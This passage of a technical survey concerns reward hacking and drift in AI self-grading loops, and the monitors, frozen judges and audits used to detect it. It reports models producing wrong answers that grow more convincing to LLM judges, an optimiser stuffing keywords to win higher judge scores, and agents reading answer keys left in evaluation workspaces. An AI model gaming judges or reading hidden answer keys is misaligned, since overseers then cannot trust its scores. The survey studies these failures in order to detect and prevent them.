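These results complicate the case for fresh human labels, because people who spend all day with a system's outputs may be influenced by them. Their labels may then fail to tie the system to human intent. Labels made before the system existed avoid this influence, but they can't reflect good reasons that arose later for changing a standard.

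### A frozen judge with calibrated confidence

A judge can be less exploitable if it gives doubtful answers only partial credit. Agnihotri and Kapoor (November 2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built a reward from a judge with about 26 billion parameters. The judge reads a maths problem and a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They asked it each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They adjusted the probabilities with two numbers, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and then froze everything.

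A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives a 0.8 probability of being correct are correct. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by probability and averaged the gap between the judge's probability and the share of correct answers. If 70 of 100 answers rated at 0.8 were correct, that band's gap would be 0.1.

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 100 steps on the judge's rewards. The judge's calibration error was 0.074 on the 25,600 answers the model wrote during training. A standard judge with the same underlying model, prompt and adjustment procedure had an error of 0.141 in its own run. The calibrated judge's average reward stayed slightly below the Qwen model's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

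| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Standard judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge trained the model about as well as the answer key did. Its lead over the standard judge was within the margin of error, so halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better model. One reason is that in 57 per cent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left little difference for a better judge to detect.

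The judge was less well calibrated on difficult problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 per cent were. After this training, the model scored 74.1 per cent on MATH-500, against 75.3 per cent when trained with correct answers. The experiment covered one small model, one random seed and only mathematics, and 100 steps may be too few for exploitation to appear. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the model it trained, and a judge no stronger than that model might be much easier to fool.

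### Comparing anchors

| Anchor | What it fixes | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels | Who decides which new outputs are better | Often a dollar or more per judgement, every round | People miss hidden mistakes, and the outputs may change their tastes |
| Retained human data | Past examples and verdicts | Collecting rare examples; retraining on old data | It gives little guidance on new kinds of output |
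| KL penalty | The model from which training measures distance | Running a second model | It restrains good and bad changes alike, and its hold weakens if the reference model keeps changing |
| Frozen or calibrated judge | The scoring rule | Often under a cent per verdict, plus labels for calibration | Training finds its blind spots, and its confidence may be wrong on new tasks |
| Minimal criterion | A standard that every output has to meet | Expertise to write it | It doesn't rank outputs that pass, and a strict one blocks useful steps |
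| Code or proof checker | Whether an output meets a formal specification | Writing the specification | The specification may omit what people wanted |

A KL penalty and a minimal criterion, like the one in novelty search, constrain the outputs. Both can slow the damage from a judge that has started to score the wrong things highly, but neither corrects the judge. Human labels can correct it, but only if training keeps using them, and Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop did not keep using them.

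Some designs compromise by making fewer calls to a stronger model. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the stronger model to write one good answer to each prompt. The small model then writes several answers and scores them, using the good one as a reference. For 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, this takes 10,000 calls to the stronger model, whereas having it score every answer would take 80,000. The paper proves that the training signal preserves the order of the small model's scores, but not that this order is right.

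Even a judge tested against human labels can be less reliable than its test results suggest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned its instructions on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them 51.9 per cent of the time. In another case, a judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so an optimiser began wrapping every explanation in standard text full of them.

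Exact checkers avoid this kind of persuasion, but they check only what their specification covers. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem somebody needed. The checker also has to be out of the system's reach. In some early runs described in the same paper, agents could read the answer key by opening files in workspaces that held the results of previous evaluations.

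### Goals with no checkable answer

Nobody can write a program that decides whether an essay is insightful or whether advice is wise. One approach is to anchor a judge on tasks with known answers and hope that its skill, or at least the accuracy of its stated uncertainty, carries over to tasks without them.

Some evidence supports this. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their adjustment only on mathematics, then applied it to general knowledge, graduate-level science, instruction following and code. The adjustment reduced calibration error in all four, while the same procedure made the standard judge worse in all four. Absolute Zero's training on code also improved mathematics, and R-Zero's training on mathematics improved general reasoning. But these gains were in solving problems, which is a different skill from judging answers.

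The carry-over was weakest for code. Only 74 per cent of the programs to which the calibrated judge gave a probability above 0.9 were correct. A judge that reads a program without running it can easily miss a rare case in which the program fails. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that judges which reason before answering do better on validation tests, but this advantage often shrinks or reverses once a model trains against them. A judge could therefore pass a test of carry-over and still fail when used as a reward.

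All four of those domains also have checkable answers, which let Agnihotri and Kapoor measure the error. None of this is direct evidence about essays or advice. A judge that works in mathematics seems less likely to carry over to essays than to science, because noticing a false step in a proof doesn't require knowing what a reader would find useful.

Finding out would take human verdicts on essays, which the checkable anchor was supposed to replace, but it might not take many. For code, 100 labelled examples reduced the calibrated judge's error from 0.142 to 0.090, and 100 human judgements of essays might cost a few hundred dollars. The harder problem is that readers disagree about essays and can mistake fluent writing for insight. A judge calibrated to their verdicts would reproduce that mistake, and giving the anchor more weight would not remove it, just as it does not remove the error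 c in the simple model.

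## Checks that detect a drifting criterion

A criterion that has drifted still gives high scores to the outputs it has drifted toward, so its scores alone can't reveal the drift. Someone has to compare them with something else, and the choice of comparison determines which faults the check can find.

### Comparing verdicts with hidden answers

Where correct answers exist, the most direct check is to keep some of them away from the system and use them only for testing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, audited a self-grading loop in this way. The model was Qwen3-4B, and the questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each round went like this:

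1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. DPO trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted to answers it had rejected.
4. A program compared the model's answers to 1,319 separate questions with the answer key. The results never entered a prompt or a training signal.

Zhou calls the answer key a "hidden anchor", but it does not influence the criterion, so it is a check rather than an anchor as defined earlier.

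The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent.

The pass rate depends on three quantities. If a is the model's accuracy, h the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

pass rate = a·h + (1 − a)·f.

At the start, h was 0.96 and f was 0.65, so the judge was already poor. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, f then rose to 0.91 while h hardly changed. Under the formula, the judge can overstate accuracy by at most 1 − a, which is 10 points for a model that is right 90 per cent of the time.

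Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. When similar models could reason first, their accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88 and the gap was 0.09 to 0.13. The gap of 0.74 therefore shows what can happen when a model gets most questions wrong, not what usually happens on school mathematics.

Most of the rise was reward hacking. Zhou froze the starting judge and showed it wrong answers to 128 of the test questions, from before and after training. It accepted 65 per cent of the earlier answers and 89 per cent of the later ones. Since the judge hadn't changed, the wrong answers must have become more convincing to it. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap barely changed.

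### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Using several judges is a precaution, but they can all accept the same wrong answer. Zhou formed a panel from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. After training, the panel still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers in the detailed run and an average of 65 per cent over three runs.

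In that detailed run, an answer that all three judges accepted had about a 31 per cent chance of being right before training and a 23 per cent chance afterwards. An answer picked at random had a 20 per cent chance, so after training, unanimous acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

Shared mistakes explain only part of this. The three judges separately accepted 91, 57 and 92 per cent of the wrong answers, so all three would still have accepted 47 per cent if their errors had been independent. The larger problem is that training a model to score well with the Qwen judge also made the other two accept its wrong answers more often. Before training, Llama accepted 48 per cent of wrong answers and Gemma accepted 76 per cent.

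Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41 to 73 per cent, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen model outside the panel from 56 to 85 per cent. Judges can agree on an answer without any of them having checked it if they all respond to how plausible it looks.

One change that did work was making the judge write down its own answer before comparing. The judge then accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, down from 71.9 per cent when Zhou told it to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure. It could see the answer it was checking in both cases. The test used only 128 questions, so 1.2 per cent is about one mistake. But when the judge solved the problem without seeing the answer it was checking, it had about the same error rate on all 1,319 questions and accepted 97 per cent of the right answers.

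A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. This judge solved 93 per cent of the problems by itself, so it should have accepted at most 7 per cent of the wrong answers. When told to recompute, it accepted 71.9 per cent of them, so it wasn't working independently.

The remedy requires a judge that can do the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems, without any training, by having a judge choose its favourite from 16 candidate programs. Committing to its own solution first raised the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, but lowered it from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion. The method also needs answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and advice.

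### How many labels an audit needs

For tasks without an answer key, people have to label a sample of outputs. Suppose that the model's true accuracy is 75 per cent and people label n outputs chosen at random. The 95 per cent interval around their estimate is

± 1.96 √(0.75 × 0.25 / n).

For an interval of ±5 points, n has to be about 290.

That isn't enough to find a 5-point gap reliably. If the judge passes 80 per cent of outputs and 75 per cent are really good, the estimate from 290 labels will be far enough below 80 to count as significant only about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap requires

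n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 590.

This treats the judge's pass rate as exact, which is reasonable because the judge can score thousands of outputs cheaply. At a dollar per human label, the audit costs about $590. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many labels.

A failure as large as the one in Zhou's main experiment takes far fewer labels to find. If people labeled 20 answers, they would find about four right, while the judge's pass rate would imply about 19.

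Repeating the audit raises the risk of a false alarm. A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong, so 20 independent tests have a 64 per cent chance of giving at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent among the planned tests. With ten tests at 0.5 per cent each, detecting the same 5-point gap takes about 1,000 labels per test.

Some teams check for drift after every new output, for as long as a product is in use. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated this with an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores. The test gave a false alarm in 75 per cent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

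In Li's alternative, the monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the judge's scores have moved relative to human labels. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. Li ran ten such series of bets at once, one for each direction of change in five qualities, and set the alarm at 100 units to keep the total risk of a false alarm below 10 per cent. False alarms occurred in 2 of 60 runs.

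Audit labels have to stay out of training, for the same reason as the fixed pairs in an agreement test. Even using them only to choose the best checkpoint biases the result. If ten checkpoints are equally good and people audit each one with its own 290 labels, the highest estimate will be about 4 percentage points too high on average. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled set to decide when to stop label-free training. This is sensible, but measuring the final model then requires a second labelled set.

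Agnihotri and Kapoor kept the two uses apart while training with their calibrated judge. A program compared every answer with the key and logged the result, which had zero weight in the reward. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a different approach, in which people label about 300 outputs a week. The labels then join the data for tuning the judge, so each batch is a fair test of that week's judge but not of later ones.

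### Current players against their ancestors

Co-evolving players have no fixed standard to be scored against, because their scores depend on their opponents. In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed testing each player against past opponents. After a run, the best player of each generation in one population plays the best opponent from each generation up to its own, and a grid of shaded squares shows the results.

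If players are improving steadily, they beat their ancestors' opponents, and the grid's shading changes smoothly with the opponent's age. If they are cycling regularly, a player beats recent opponents but loses to some from a few generations earlier, so the grid has diagonal stripes. The test would reveal the decline in Watson and Pollack's game, in which a population could win at every step and end up losing to its first member.

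Real grids are harder to read. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) found 22 published examples. Eight showed progress, four showed none, ten had an irregular tartan pattern, and none had regular stripes. They evolved players of rock, paper, scissors and showed that a tartan pattern can come from irregular cycling or from random change. So a grid can show that players have lost an old ability, but not why.

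A full tournament between champions also takes many contests. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated creatures that competed for a cube over 500 generations. A full tournament would have needed 250,000 contests. They used every tenth champion, which reduced the number to 2,500 and still showed the long-term trends.

Rosin and Belew's hall of fame instead uses old opponents in selection. It stores past champions, and new players must compete against them as well as against current opponents, so the old champions are part of the criterion.

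Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano that compared predators and prey evolved with and without a hall of fame. Players evolved with it beat their own ancestors more reliably, but in some circumstances they lost to players evolved without it. Selection had rewarded them for beating old champions, so their success against those champions was weak evidence of general strength. Miconi and Channon recommend contests between players from separate runs, which have never met each other's ancestors.

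### Old and new judges in one table

The same idea works for a model that grades its own answers. Developers can save the judge and a sample of outputs from an early round, then have the old and new judges score both the old and the new outputs. In this invented example, scores are averages out of ten:

| What happened | Old judge, old outputs | Old judge, new outputs | New judge, old outputs | New judge, new outputs |
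|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator improved | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| The judge became more lenient | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| The judge came to favour something in the new outputs | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

An ordinary training log records only the first and last scores, so it would show a rise from 6.0 to 7.5 in every case. The cases differ in the middle two columns. Meta-Rewarding made part of this comparison by having successive judges score the same old answers, and found that the average score had risen.

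The table separates changes in the judge from changes in the outputs, but it doesn't show whether either change is good. In the bottom row, the new judge may have learned to recognise a real merit that the old one missed. The top row is ambiguous too, because outputs that exploit a flaw in both judges would produce the same numbers. Zhou's frozen judge, for instance, accepted more of the later wrong answers although accuracy had not improved. People still have to judge some of the outputs, but the extra scoring takes little work and the table can show them which ones to look at first.

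### Monitoring a judge in use

Sometimes the old judge is no longer available. Many companies pay an AI developer for access to a judge that scores their product's outputs, and the developer may replace the judge without telling them. If scores then fall, a company can't tell whether its product got worse or the new judge is stricter.

Li's solution is a fixed set of outputs with human labels. After every few new outputs, the current judge rescores one item from the set. The items and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels means the judge has changed.

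Li tested this with a real replacement of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by between 0.02 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled items and one rescored for every five outputs, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 outputs. With 50 items and one rescored for every 20 outputs, the monitor detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each task.

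A stricter judge can also set off the alarm intended for the product. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the alarm on the fixed items sounds first, or within a set number of outputs after the product's alarm. With that number set to 300, the rule correctly attributed the change to a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. The product had also got worse in half of those runs, but the rule can't report both changes at once.

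Fixed items can miss some failures, because a judge may still score them correctly while failing on new kinds of output. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for any loss of agreement with people as the cases change, even if the judge stays the same. When the judge hasn't changed, this loss isn't criterion drift, but it can do as much damage. Self-training makes it more likely by changing the outputs every round.

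Detecting drift in the criterion requires labels on recent outputs, like the weekly sample in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*. People reading that sample also noticed recurring faults that did not necessarily lower the agreement score, because the scoring instructions didn't cover them. A fixed set of labeled outputs is still useful when someone revises those instructions, since *PromptOps* warns that fixing known failures can spoil verdicts that used to be right.

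### A control without selection

Some apparent progress would occur even if the criterion had no effect. In an evolving population, mutation keeps producing new genotypes, and a few of them last a long time by luck. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, measured this effect by giving each run a "neutral shadow", a second population that copies its births and deaths:

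- When a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, with the same mutation rate.
- When a creature dies in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies.

In the shadow, a genotype's merits have no effect on whether it spreads or survives. If genotypes last longer in the real run than in the shadow, selection is probably preserving them.

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. With very low or very high mutation rates, Echo looked the same as its shadow. With moderate rates and frequent interaction, its genotypes lasted longer than the shadow's, although their variety stopped growing. The shadow often contained more genotypes than Echo because natural selection removes poorly adapted ones, so measuring progress by variety alone would have favored the random population.

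Fossil families showed adaptation with no limit on their variety, but Echo never did. The comparison was uneven, because there was no shadow model for the fossils. Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that any family found in the fossil record had been well adapted.

Channon later reported in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that Geb, a simulated world of agents controlled by evolving neural networks, had passed the test. Channon then criticised the test, mainly for how it uses the shadow to adjust the measurements, and Geb also passed a revised version.

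Passing this check shows that selection is preserving something, but not necessarily something people want. For example, the runaway sexual selection in Lande's model would differ clearly from a shadow with random mating, even though it reduces the males' survival.

The closest equivalent for a language model is a training run with random rewards. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, random rewards hardly improved the model, so most of the model's gain came from the calibrated judge's verdicts.

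Running a copy of a self-grading loop that picks the winner of each pair at random could also help explain a fall in agreement with people. Suppose agreement drops from 80 to 70 per cent in the original loop and from 80 to 77 in this control. About 3 of the 10 points would then come from continued training of any kind, and the other 7 from the loop's own verdicts. The control requires a second training run, whereas a neutral shadow takes very little computation because its creatures only reproduce and die.

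### Warning signals that need no labels

Training produces many numbers that engineers can watch without paying for labels. Most of them also change when training is going well.

| Signal | How it can change in a failing run | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Jumps towards its maximum | It also rises when outputs improve |
| KL divergence | Jumps | Useful learning also moves a model away from its starting point |
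| Entropy | Falls as text becomes predictable, or rises as it becomes random | Successful sharpening also lowers it |
| Length | Shrinks or grows | Better answers may be shorter or longer |
| Repetition | Grows | Many failures involve none |

In the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues studied, the reward and the KL divergence both jumped when accuracy began to fall. An alarm on either would have prompted engineers to return to an earlier checkpoint, but it would not have warned them before the fall began. In the slow decline that He and colleagues saw, there may be no clear jump to set off an alarm.

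Entropy was misleading in the same collapse because the model's wording became less predictable while its final answers became more predictable. Engineers who measured only the entropy of the text might have concluded that the model was still exploring. A better signal for this failure is the share of different questions that receive the same answer. That check would still miss some failures, such as Ding's networks, which gave balanced answers unrelated to the sums.

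How answer length changes as the criterion drifts depends on the model. In Zhou's experiments with Qwen, the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter. Zhou also ran the loop five times with a Gemma model. In three of those runs, the judge's pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy, and the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14 per cent to at least 40. In the other two, that share ended at 12 and 23 per cent. An alarm for growing length would have detected the failure in Gemma but missed it in Qwen.

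Zhou's risk score can warn of drift before training, but it requires labels. It is the share of wrong answers that the starting judge accepts, multiplied by the model's error rate. For Qwen3-4B without reasoning, it is 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. For a Llama judge that accepted only 13 per cent of its own model's wrong answers, the score could be no higher than 0.13, and the loop went wrong less severely. The score ranks settings by risk but can't predict a particular run. For example, the five Gemma runs all began with the same model and judge, so they had the same score.

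Cheap signals could still help decide when to use a more expensive check. Li tested this with a cheap judge that scored every output and an expensive one that scored a sample. When the expensive judge's results determined how often it was used, the monitor could detect a fall in quality on one topic for about a quarter of the cost of using that judge on everything, though it took longer. Rules based on the cheap judge's scores either sent most outputs to the expensive judge or never reacted, because the cheap judge overrated the outputs that had got worse. Any label-free signal can have a similar blind spot, so people need to label some randomly chosen outputs even when every signal looks normal.
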